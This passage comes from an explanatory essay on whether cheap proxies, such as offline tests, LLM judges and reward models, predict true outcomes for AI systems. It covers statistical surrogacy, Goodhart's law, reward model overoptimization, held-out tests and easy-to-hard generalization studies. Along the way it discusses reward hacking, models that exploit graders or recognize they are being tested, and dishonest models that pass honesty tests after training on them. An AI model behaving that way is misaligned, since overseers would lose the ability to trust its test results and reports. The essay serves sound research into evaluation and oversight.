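A company that has run both an offline test and an A/B test on each past change can estimate trial-level surrogacy from its records. But each test only estimates a change's effect, and errors in these estimates usually make the relationship between the two effects look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, which measures effects in percentage points, the company has records of 200 changes, and the R-squared between the true effects is 0.6.

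| | Effect on the offline test (S) | Effect on resolved requests (T) |
|---|---|---|
| Average true effect | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Variance of the true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance of the measurement error | 1 | 0.09 |
| Real share of the observed variance | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.09/0.18 = 0.5 |

The R-squared that the company observes is the true one multiplied by both shares:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

An analyst who took 0.24 at face value might discard a useful test. The company can remove most of the distortion by subtracting the error variances from the observed variances before calculating the R-squared. It knows roughly how large the measurement errors are because they depend on the number of tasks and users. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with a true R-squared of 0.5 and errors as large as the real variation. The uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one averaged 0.53.

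This correction assumes that the errors in the two effects are unrelated. In the colorectal cancer trials, they were strongly correlated because the same patients supplied both endpoints. A company can create the same problem by having the judge score the same conversations that the company measures in the A/B test. With a correlation of only 0.3 between the errors, the corrected R-squared in Schultzberg's example averages 0.86 instead of about 0.6, which makes the AI test look much more predictive than it is.

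Suppose a new change raises the offline score by 3 points. The model fitted to past changes predicts

effect on T = 0.05 + 0.093 × (3 − 0.5) = 0.28 points

with a standard deviation of 0.22 points around that prediction. If the effects follow a normal distribution, there is still about a 10% chance that the change does users no good or harms them. Before the offline test, that chance was about 43%, since the average change barely helps. A measured gain of 1 point would have lowered it only to about 33%.

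Schultzberg uses this calculation to define a surrogate threshold effect for AI tests. If the company accepts a 10% risk of no real gain, the threshold is a measured gain of 2.94 points. It can release changes above the threshold without an A/B test and drop those below −3.02 points, where the chance of a real gain is at most 10%. Only 14% of changes are above 2.94 and 6% are below −3.02, so about 80% still need an A/B test. The threshold rises to 4.84 points if the R-squared is 0.3, or to 5.18 points if the offline measurement error doubles.

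These figures assume that the company knows the relationship exactly. When Schultzberg estimated it from simulated records of 100 changes each, a rule meant to keep useless or harmful changes below 5% of untested releases failed for 20% of the records. With 400 changes per record, it failed for 6%.

The past changes must also be of the same kind as the new one. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of change, where the offline test has an R-squared of zero within each kind. Pooling them gives an R-squared of 0.81, because one kind usually improves both S and T and the other usually worsens both. Likewise, a benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones may not predict the effect of a small change to one model. Developers of behavioral fixes must decide how broadly to define a kind of change, as cancer researchers must with classes of drugs, and the developers may have far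 fewer past cases.

### Judges that are less accurate on one arm

A judge with the same error rates on both versions of a system only shrinks the measured effect. In Schultzberg's example, a judge passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, so a 2-point rise in the share of good replies raises the measured pass rate by 1.7 points. If the effect of every change shrinks by the same proportion, the R-squared stays the same.

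The measured difference between versions can change sign if the judge is slightly less accurate on one of them. Suppose the new version's style leads the judge to pass only 87% of its good replies. With 10,000 replies from each version, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 6,300 | 6,500 |
| Good replies that the judge passes | 5,670 (90%) | 5,655 (87%) |
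| Bad replies that the judge passes | 185 (5%) | 175 (5%) |
| Measured pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The new version is 2 points better, but it scores 0.25 points lower on the test. Adding tasks would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. If the company knew only that the judge's accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between versions, a measured effect of −0.25 would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2.

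The difference can also favor the new version. Language models tend to rate their own writing too highly, so replacing the old model with the one that serves as judge could raise the score even if the replies are no better. Evaluators can correct for this by having people label a sample of replies from both versions and estimating the judge's accuracy separately for each. This works for support replies because people can tell whether they are correct.

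### Drift and randomized audits

Once a company releases high-scoring changes without A/B tests, it stops learning how those changes affect users. In the support example, the company runs A/B tests only on changes with measured effects between about −3.0 and +2.9 points. Large gains on the offline test could stop helping customers without those A/B tests showing any problem. Schultzberg proves that the same A/B data are compatible with any failure rate among the untested releases, so no analysis of those data can rule out a high failure rate.

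He also simulates a case that resembles reward hacking. After a certain point, raising the true offline score by more than 2 points starts to make the outcome for users worse. The company still releases about 19 of every 150 proposed changes without an A/B test. About six of those 19 (31%) do no good or cause harm, although the company meant to allow at most 10%. A statistical alarm that monitors the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

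The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the high-scoring changes anyway. Because the sample is random, the audited changes are representative of the rest. When the company audits 40% of the high-scoring changes, the same type of alarm detects the problem in 96% of runs, at a median of 3.5 review periods after the problem begins. The company can audit a change without delaying its release by giving it to most users and keeping a small group on the old version.

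A company that is satisfied with its offline test has little reason to keep paying for these audits, just as a drug company does for confirmatory trials once its drug has accelerated approval.

### Results from real products

Schultzberg tried the method on records from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same article on random groups of readers. He selected 183 independent comparisons of two headlines. For the offline test, GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, on a scale from 0 to 100. T was the share of readers who clicked. The corrected R-squared was only 0.023, although both effects were measured fairly precisely. The calculated threshold was 134 points, above the scale's maximum, so the rule would have released none of the 183 changes without an A/B test.

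This shows that the rule can recognize a useless surrogate, but it is little evidence about AI tests in general. Readers may be less likely to click on a headline that already contains the whole story, so there was no strong reason to expect clarity to predict clicks. The headlines were also not changes to an AI system.

A more direct test comes from GitHub Copilot, which suggests edits as programmers type. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) compared several offline scores with user behavior in 20 full A/B tests of candidate models. They analyzed the two phases of development separately, mostly with 8 to 10 tests in each. None of the correlations they displayed was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

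On one benchmark, higher-scoring candidates tended to have more of their suggestions accepted, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.05 in the two phases. But they also tended to have more suggestions dismissed, with much stronger correlations of 0.84 and 0.60. The benchmark may partly reward models for making more suggestions. On another benchmark, when a model declined more often to make a suggestion, users tended to keep slightly more of its code in the first phase and slightly less in the second.

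The most consistent score was the ratio of predicted acceptances to predicted rejections. A higher ratio correlated with fewer dismissals in both phases (−0.71 and −0.45), although the confidence interval for the second phase ran from −0.92 to +0.34. With so few A/B tests and no correction for measurement noise, a useful relationship could easily have gone undetected. The results show that a good benchmark score was not yet grounds for skipping an A/B test, but they do not show that the benchmarks are worthless.

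Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report better results from the financial company Nubank in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. They gave real customers ten variants of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. The two variants that reduced failures on the offline tests most, by about 20 to 25 percentage points, also raised a customer satisfaction score most, by 37 points. Another variant barely improved either measure.

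This may be partly because the variants differed so much. The baseline could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, while later variants could track a delivery and order a replacement card. The effect of such additions is easier to predict than the effect of a small adjustment. The company also used the tests to exclude unpromising variants before customers saw them, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked them.

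*A/B Agent* (2026), which uses a language model to score proposed product strategies, also found a positive correlation. Its overall scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the later A/B results (R-squared of about 0.45).

Accuracy figures for such predictions can mislead when most changes succeed. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that in published collections of A/B tests, the new version usually wins. A judge that always picks the new version is right about 75–85% of the time on these collections, but a company would learn nothing from it.

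### Calibrating a cheap judge

A judge's score may be a poor substitute for the true outcome but still contain enough information to predict it. Economists use a similar idea when the outcome they care about takes years to observe. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one, called the *surrogate index*, and then estimates the treatment's effect on that prediction.

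They tested the method on a randomized trial of a job assistance program in California. An index based on employment in the first six quarters gave nearly the same estimate of the program's effect in Riverside as nine years of employment data. Employment in any single quarter gave a badly biased estimate. The index also predicted the pattern of effects in three other places fairly well.

Besides random assignment, a surrogate index needs two assumptions. Prentice's surrogacy criterion must hold for the short-term outcomes as a set, and the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in the new experiment as in the data used to build the index (*comparability*). *PROXIMA* (2026) cites an evaluation of the method on 200 A/B tests at Netflix, where predictions from 14 days of data agreed with the 63-day results 95% of the time, but only 79% of the launches that the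 index favored were right.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) applies the idea to AI judges. A cheap judge scores every response (S), and a more trusted source labels a small random sample (T). Landesberg and Narayan use this sample to fit a curve, f, that converts each judge score into the average trusted label for responses with that score, then apply the curve to the responses without trusted labels. The curve can also account for a response's length, since judges often favor long responses whether or not they are better.

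A curve fitted on one model may be wrong for another whose style the judge likes more. Landesberg and Narayan therefore collect about 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new model or setting and check the average difference between label and prediction:

true average − predicted average = average of (T − f(S))

If the difference is close to zero, they keep using the curve. Otherwise, they refit it or decline to report a quality level for that model. The audit measures comparability instead of assuming it, but only on average, so it would miss errors that cancel out between two groups of users.

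Their main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They compared five systems: a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, an identical copy, the same model with a different prompt, a larger Llama model, and a model instructed to give unhelpful, confusing answers. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the trusted labels cost about 16 times as much per response.

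Using nearly all the prompts and trusted labels for 5% of the responses, the method ordered 99% of pairs of systems correctly, at about one-fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything. Across all the sample sizes and shares of labels tested, its accuracy averaged 94%, compared with 91% for the raw scores. The improvement is modest partly because some comparisons were easy. The five systems form only ten pairs, and four of these include the deliberately unhelpful system.

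Calibration made a larger difference to the estimates of quality. In 50 repetitions, the usual 95% confidence intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value. After calibration, and once the intervals allowed for uncertainty in the calibration curve, about 95% of them did.

The audit passed the copy, the reworded prompt and the larger model. It flagged the unhelpful system, whose trusted labels averaged 0.31 below the calibrated predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who relied on the curve alone would have greatly overrated that system. In a separate experiment on programming problems, with unit tests as the true outcome, GPT-4o mini judged its own solutions, and the audit found a shift of −0.065. A difference of this kind between arms can reverse the sign of an effect.

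In the main experiment, however, the trusted labels came from another language model, GPT-5. The experiment shows that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's verdicts and that an audit can detect when it stops doing so, but not that either model's verdicts match what users need. If both models overrated the same confident but wrong answer, the prediction would be close to the label, and the audit would miss the error.

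### The need for true outcomes

Landesberg and Narayan assume that a developer can buy trusted labels for every new model. Schultzberg's rule needs measurements of how a hundred or more past changes affected users, followed by audits for as long as the rule is in use. Both methods let a developer collect fewer true outcomes, but both still need some.

True outcomes are expensive to collect for a support agent, but they may not exist at all for a verdict on a safety experiment. A judge that shares the experts' systematic errors would pass an audit against their labels, while one that avoids those errors might fail. AI help might make the experts' labels more accurate, but someone would still have to show that it did.

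Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, find a similar limit when language models replace human participants. On Upworthy data, the models' raw responses recovered only 39% of the headlines' effect on people, and calibration against human responses closed the gap. But they conclude that, in general, nobody can verify the necessary assumptions for a new kind of treatment without human outcomes, and these assumptions are hardest to justify where replacing people would help most.

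An AI developer could record how much each past behavioral fix changed results on coding tests and on the stand-in tasks that Bowkis and colleagues propose. A high R-squared between the two sets of changes would be evidence that gains on coding tests extend to other work. But a randomized audit would need true outcomes from hard-to-oversee tasks to show that the same relationship holds there.

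## What changes when the proxy is also the training target

A surrogate that was reliable before training may become unreliable because of it, since AI training makes thousands of adjustments to the model, each aimed at raising its score on the surrogate. Chemists may also screen thousands of compounds against a laboratory measure, but once they have chosen one, the measure no longer changes the drug. Encainide, for example, remained the same molecule throughout its trial, whatever the heart recordings showed.

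AI developers also replace their models every few months, and a behavioral fix may act differently on each new one. Evidence from a twenty-year-old drug trial still applies because the pill sold today contains the same molecule. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognize when its behavior is being tested. But AI developers can repeat an experiment far more quickly and cheaply than a drug company can.

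### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose a developer tests many candidate models, and each score is the candidate's true quality plus an independent random error. Quality and error are both normally distributed, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.9. If the developer keeps the top 1% by score, those candidates' scores average 3.0 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but their true quality averages only 2.4, because some of them reached the top through luck. Within this group, the correlation between score and quality is 0.54.

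Selection still helps in this case, but it can do harm when errors are rare and large. For example, 9,990 of 10,000 candidates might have scores equal to their true quality, spread evenly from 0 to 100. The other ten score 110 through a loophole, although their quality is 20. Across all 10,000 candidates, the correlation between score and quality is 0.995.

| Candidates kept, by score | Average true quality |
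|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 50 |
| Top 1,000 | 94 |
| Top 100 | 92 |
| Top 10 | 20 |

The top ten are all exploiters, and they are much worse than a candidate picked at random. The near-perfect correlation came from ordinary candidates, so it doesn't hold for the unusual ones that strong selection picks out.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied scores whose errors follow a power law, which makes very large errors far more common than under the normal distribution. When true quality has a fixed maximum, they estimate that selecting by score can become counterproductive once the developer keeps less than about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.9, this threshold is roughly the top half. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

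They also simulated a content recommendation algorithm, using a test that underestimated how addictive the content was. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The setting with the highest test score, 61,099, scored only 986 on true satisfaction. The best available setting scored 56,539 on true satisfaction.

### Reward models under optimization

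Developers often train AI models against a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this optimization increases. Because human labels were expensive, the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels.

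They optimized against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the curve was

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak.

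Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in the gold score. With such errors, the expected gold score is a fixed fraction of the proxy score, so it would have kept rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. Either the proxies' errors had some other distribution, or optimization was changing how the proxy score related to the gold score.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but later work found similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that training methods that learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize and follow the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

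Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each one could deliver. In theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

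√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes about log M, further optimization brings no real gain and may do harm. To double the amount of useful optimization, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

The predicted dependence on M fitted the results well, with an R-squared of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

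In these gold-model experiments, every noiseless label was correct by definition, and the proxies made errors because they were small or were trained on too few comparisons. More comparisons would not correct the errors that people share on tasks that are hard to oversee.

### Whether the relationship turns negative by default

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a stronger claim. They argue that under continued optimization, a negative relationship between the proxy and the developer's true goal is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. The argument has four steps:

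1. The proxy always differs from the goal, because nobody can write down human preferences exactly and because training data are finite.
2. The effect of strong optimization depends on how often the error takes extreme values, compared with the goal.
3. For a general-purpose system, the error can grow in the many respects that the proxy doesn't constrain, so extreme errors are likely.
4. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a limit on optimization.

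The first step is hard to dispute. The second relies on theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and on later work by Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. These results cover only particular distributions. In the table below, a *heavy tail* means extreme values are fairly common, as with a power law.

| True quality | Error in the score | Effect of ever stricter selection |
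|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, with less spread | The correlation falls toward zero, but quality keeps rising |
| Heavy tail | Independent, with a lighter tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Between fixed limits | Independent, exponential | Quality rises and then levels off |
| Between fixed limits | Independent, heavy tail | Quality rises, then falls back to its starting level |
| Exponential | Heavy tail, with the largest errors where quality is lowest | Quality falls to its minimum |

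The selected candidates end up worse than unselected ones only in the last case. This happens because large errors are linked to low quality. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, quality even falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so comparing the two tails is not enough to predict the outcome.

Maier and colleagues must therefore also assume that the largest errors occur where the model's true conduct is worst. This is quite plausible for reward hacking, because a model that exploits a grader can get a perfect score without doing the task at all, like the ten exploiters in the example. It is less plausible for a reward model that slightly overrates long answers.

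The third step is a judgment about how AI systems fail, and it has little direct evidence behind it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, both by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and by searching for texts with unusually high scores. One set of results was ambiguous, but overall the scores were consistent with light tails. This is evidence against the third step, but it is weak because the models were small and light-tailed scores do not guarantee light-tailed errors.

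Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors do have heavy tails, limiting the KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the model becomes more useful. The model can stay very close to the original and earn an enormous proxy reward by producing an extreme answer on rare occasions, without becoming any more useful.

Scores with a limit have this problem too. A cheating rate can't fall below zero, but two models that never cheat on a test may behave very differently elsewhere. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that when the score is limited and the harm is not, the largest errors occur where the harm is greatest.

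Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They consider an agent that perfectly maximizes a fixed objective based only on outcomes. They assume that competently pursuing an arbitrary objective would be far worse than acting at random, since a random policy is too incompetent to do much damage. Under these conditions, the agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. But an agent with the right limits on its capabilities produces valuable results from the same objective.

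This model does not allow developers to revise their objectives when they notice a failure, as real developers do. That is a good reason to doubt that the result applies to coding tests, where people can find many of the faults. It is a weaker reason for doubt on tasks that are hard to oversee, where developers may not notice the failure.

So the claim of a negative default is unproven, but the experiments do support the weaker claim that a good correlation before training doesn't guarantee a good one afterwards. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping optimization early, with a safety margin, but a developer who can't locate the breaking point can't know how large the margin must be. Gao and colleagues could find the peak only because they had the gold model.

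### Training on a measure or keeping it in reserve

Suppose a developer has a fairly good test of whether a model reports its work honestly. The developer could reward the model during training for passing the test, or use the test only to reject finished models that fail it.

Some would keep the test out of training because training reinforces anything that passes, including ways to pass without being honest. Using the test only to reject finished models puts much less pressure on it. A developer who trains 100 models and keeps the best one has selected the top 1%, whereas thousands of training steps can produce behavior that would almost never arise by chance. Those who would train on the test reply that a passing model is of little use if almost every model is dishonest to begin with. Rewarding honesty early, before the model is capable enough to fool the test, might make its honesty last.

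Both effects appear in Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is honest = odds before the test × P(pass | honest) / P(pass | dishonest)

Training on the test may raise the first factor, but it usually lowers the ratio. The invented figures below show that either policy can do better than the other.

| | Test kept in reserve | Trained on the test, small benefit | Trained on the test, large benefit |
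|---|---|---|---|
| Models that are honest | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Honest models that pass | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Dishonest models that pass | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Passing models that are honest | 69% | 41% | 81% |
| Training runs needed per pass | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the last column, the test has become almost useless as a test, but the developer still gets the best model. However, the developer can't use the test results to tell the last two columns apart, because 97% of models pass in one and 99% in the other. Doing so would require other evidence about honesty.

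The first column also assumes that the developer can afford to discard several expensive models and that the runs are independent. In practice, the same team would train all the models in much the same way, so each failure is a reason to think the method rarely produces honest models and to have less trust in the next one that passes.

Developers can train on some measures and keep at least one as a *held-out test*, which they use neither in training nor in choosing a training method. This helps only if the held-out test catches bad behavior that the other measures miss. To test whether it does, researchers could train a model against one detection method and check how much worse the other methods become at catching the remaining bad behavior.

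The case for a held-out test is strongest when the real aim is good conduct on tasks that are hard to oversee, because failures on those tasks may never be discovered after release.

### Aligned-PAC: testing on requirements left out of training

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) work out how large a held-out test would have to be. They build on *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *learning*, a standard theory of when success on sampled examples extends to new ones. Their version, *Aligned-PAC*, concerns whether success on some requirements extends to others.

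A requirement consists of a kind of situation, a loss between 0 and 1 for each output, and a limit on the average loss. For example, a requirement might be that a model overstates its results in at most 5% of its reports on bug fixes. If it does so in 25% of them, it exceeds the limit by 0.20, and its squared violation is 0.04. If it does so in 1%, its violation is zero, the same as at 5%, so very good results on one requirement can't make up for failure on another.

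Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua imagine a population of such requirements that together represent what the developer wants. The developer trains on some of them. The *misalignment gap* is

average squared violation in the population − average squared violation on the training requirements

A large positive gap means that the training results overstate how well the model does. A small gap is good news only if the model also does well on the training requirements, since a model that fails everywhere has a small gap too.

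To estimate the gap, the developer fixes the model, draws N new requirements at random from the population, and tests the model on k examples of each. The developer then makes N random draws from the training requirements, with repeats allowed, and tests k new examples for each draw. For an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, their first theorem gives

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε

both rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

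N = 8 × ln(80) / 0.01 = 3,505.6, so 3,506 new requirements

k = 1 / 0.1 = 10 examples for each

total = 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples

Each of the two averages may be off by 0.05. Half of that margin allows for chance in which requirements the developer draws, and the other half allows for bias from using only ten examples. This bias makes the estimated violations too high on average, because chance can make a model appear to exceed a limit that it meets, but an estimated violation can't fall below zero.

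An error of 0.1 allows for large violations, because the violations are squared. Even if the model meets every training requirement and the estimated gap is zero, the average squared violation in the population could still be 0.1, the same as if the model exceeded every limit by 32 percentage points. Reducing the error to 0.01 with the same method would take about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a more efficient method, which tests most requirements on a few examples and only some on many.

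A developer who only wants a pass or fail result needs far less data. Suppose the aim is to reject any model that exceeds the limit by more than 10 percentage points on more than 10% of requirements. Another of their theorems calls for 60 new requirements with 35 examples each, 2,100 in all, and the model must pass all 60. If the model is bad, each requirement drawn has at least a 10% chance of being one it badly violates, and 35 examples reveal the violation at least half the time. Each draw therefore has at least a 5% chance of exposing the model, so its chance of passing all 60 is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. However, an acceptable model close to its limits may fail by bad luck.

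These guarantees hold however hard the developer optimized on the training requirements, because the new requirements played no part in training. This solves part of the problem that Goodhart's law raises. But the guarantees cover only the first use of the new requirements. A developer who changes the model after seeing the results needs another random draw of requirements, or an analysis that accounts for the reuse.

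The guarantees also depend on which requirements the developer samples from. Thousands of near-duplicates would satisfy the formula while covering very little of what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements but warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. A model can also meet the guarantees and still violate a rare but vital requirement, so developers would have to test such requirements separately. If one requirement in a thousand forbids something catastrophic, violating it completely adds at most 0.001 to the average, and 60 random draws have only about a 6% chance of including it.

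Requirements that are hard to oversee may be left out altogether, because each requirement needs a loss that someone can calculate. In self-driving, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's main example, a computer can count collisions, but it can't score a verdict on a safety experiment the same way. The guarantee does not cover requirements that developers leave out, and where experts or another model do the scoring, it covers only what those judges would accept.

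## Does skill carry over from easy to hard tasks? Controlled experiments

Researchers can use checkable tasks as stand-ins for uncheckable ones. They take hard problems with known answers, keep those answers out of training, and use them only afterward to score the model. Several groups have run such experiments since 2023, mostly to study skill, meaning how often a model gets the right answer.

Most of these studies compare versions of the same model on the same hard problems. One version is trained on easy problems, or on answers from an unreliable source, because a developer would have nothing better for tasks nobody can check. Another is trained on correct answers to hard problems, to estimate what the model could do with perfect supervision. The closer the first version's score is to the second's, the better the skill has transferred.

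### Generalization analogies

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) compared such experiments to wind tunnels, where engineers test aircraft parts before flight. They built 69 pairs of tasks, trained reward models on one task in each pair and tested them on the other. The models had to pick the better of two responses, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

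Some results looked very good. After training on easy visual puzzles, the 30-billion-parameter model LLaMA-30B was right on 75% of much harder ones. After training on Python programming, it was right on 84% of questions about US history.

But the models had often learned to prefer the response that read more like ordinary internet text, which on most questions was also the one that followed the instruction. Clymer and colleagues then wrote examples in which the response that followed the instruction read less like internet text. In a simplified version of one, the model is told to name, without using capital letters, an animal that barks, even though capitals would earn it $100. Reward models often failed on examples like this.

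The 15 hardest pairs became a benchmark. Even the methods that beat ordinary training scored near or below chance on six of the 15. A high score on a single pair is therefore weak evidence of transfer, unless the researchers chose the pair so that the likely shortcuts would fail.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Later in 2023, a team at OpenAI studied supervisors who make mistakes. If models become more capable than people, people will have to train them with judgments that are sometimes wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the person with a small language model and proceeded in three steps:

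1. They trained the small model on correct answers. Its accuracy on the test is the *weak performance*.
2. The small model labeled new examples, mistakes included, and a large model trained on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the *weak-to-strong performance*.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

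PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the large model reaches 75% after training on the flawed labels, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A large model that reproduced its supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The large models nearly always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

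| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest models |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

The last row is probably the most relevant to hard-to-oversee tasks, because it is the closest to judging open-ended work.

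The large models also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, and often copied more as training went on. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment required the hidden answers. Burns and colleagues also tried a remedy that did not need those answers. They rewarded the large model for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but no remedy worked on every task.

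A capable student cannot always make up for a poor teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend on how accurate the teacher is and how closely the student fits the teacher's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image recognition with images that differed from those the teacher learned from. The student did worse than its teacher for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

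Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, future models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may imitate human errors more easily than today's large models imitate a small model's errors. Second, the large models' original training data probably included examples of people solving similar tasks, and knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to draw out.

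### From easy problems to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used correct labels, but only on easy questions. They also changed the baseline, because a large model may beat a small supervisor before any training. Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 72% untrained and 80% after training on correct answers. If training on the small model's labels leaves the large model at 72%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6, although the training achieved nothing. Hase and colleagues therefore start from the untrained model:

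supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Here "easy" is the score on hard questions after training on easy ones, and "hard" is the score on the same questions after training on hard ones. In the example, this measure would be 0 if the small model's labels replaced the easy questions.

On science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, models usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, sometimes from only ten easy examples placed in the prompt. So few examples can hardly teach a model college physics, and Hase and colleagues conclude that they draw out knowledge the model already has. Models recovered less when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college-level questions, they recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

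Easy examples can even be better training data than hard ones when the hard ones are difficult to label. In one experiment, training on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong worked better than training on hard questions with 20% wrong. This supports training on proxy tasks, but only where skill transfers well. Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to questions that people cannot answer reliably, such as open scientific problems, and that the models may have seen some of the test questions before.

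Grading may transfer better than solving. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty and treated the answers to levels 4 and 5 as unknown. The researchers trained graders on levels 1 to 3 to judge solutions, in many cases step by step, and used them on harder problems. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a test set covering all five levels when a grader helped choose among 1,024 attempts per problem. A majority vote among 256 attempts, with no grader, solved 43% to 46%.

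A developer could use such a grader to reward work on problems without known answers. But each step in a long proof may be no harder to check than a step in a short one. It is much less clear that judging a safety experiment can be divided into steps like these.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, questioned whether the earlier studies had separated easy problems from hard ones properly. They measured difficulty by which questions language models actually get wrong, using results from more than 4,000 models for each of six benchmarks. Their method comes from educational testing:

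P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. Human measures of difficulty turned out to be a poor guide to β. The number of reasoning steps, for example, had a correlation of 0.49 with it on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another. The "hard" questions in earlier studies probably included many that models find easy.

Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest at neighboring levels and shrank as the gap widened. At large gaps, the trained models sometimes did worse than untrained ones.

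These results do not refute the earlier work on every point. The training sets were small, with about 76 questions per level in the smallest benchmark, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. The training method may also matter, since Kordi and colleagues trained models to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that skill learned through the plain form of this method did not carry over from easy to hard problems. Skill learned through the other methods tested did, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best.

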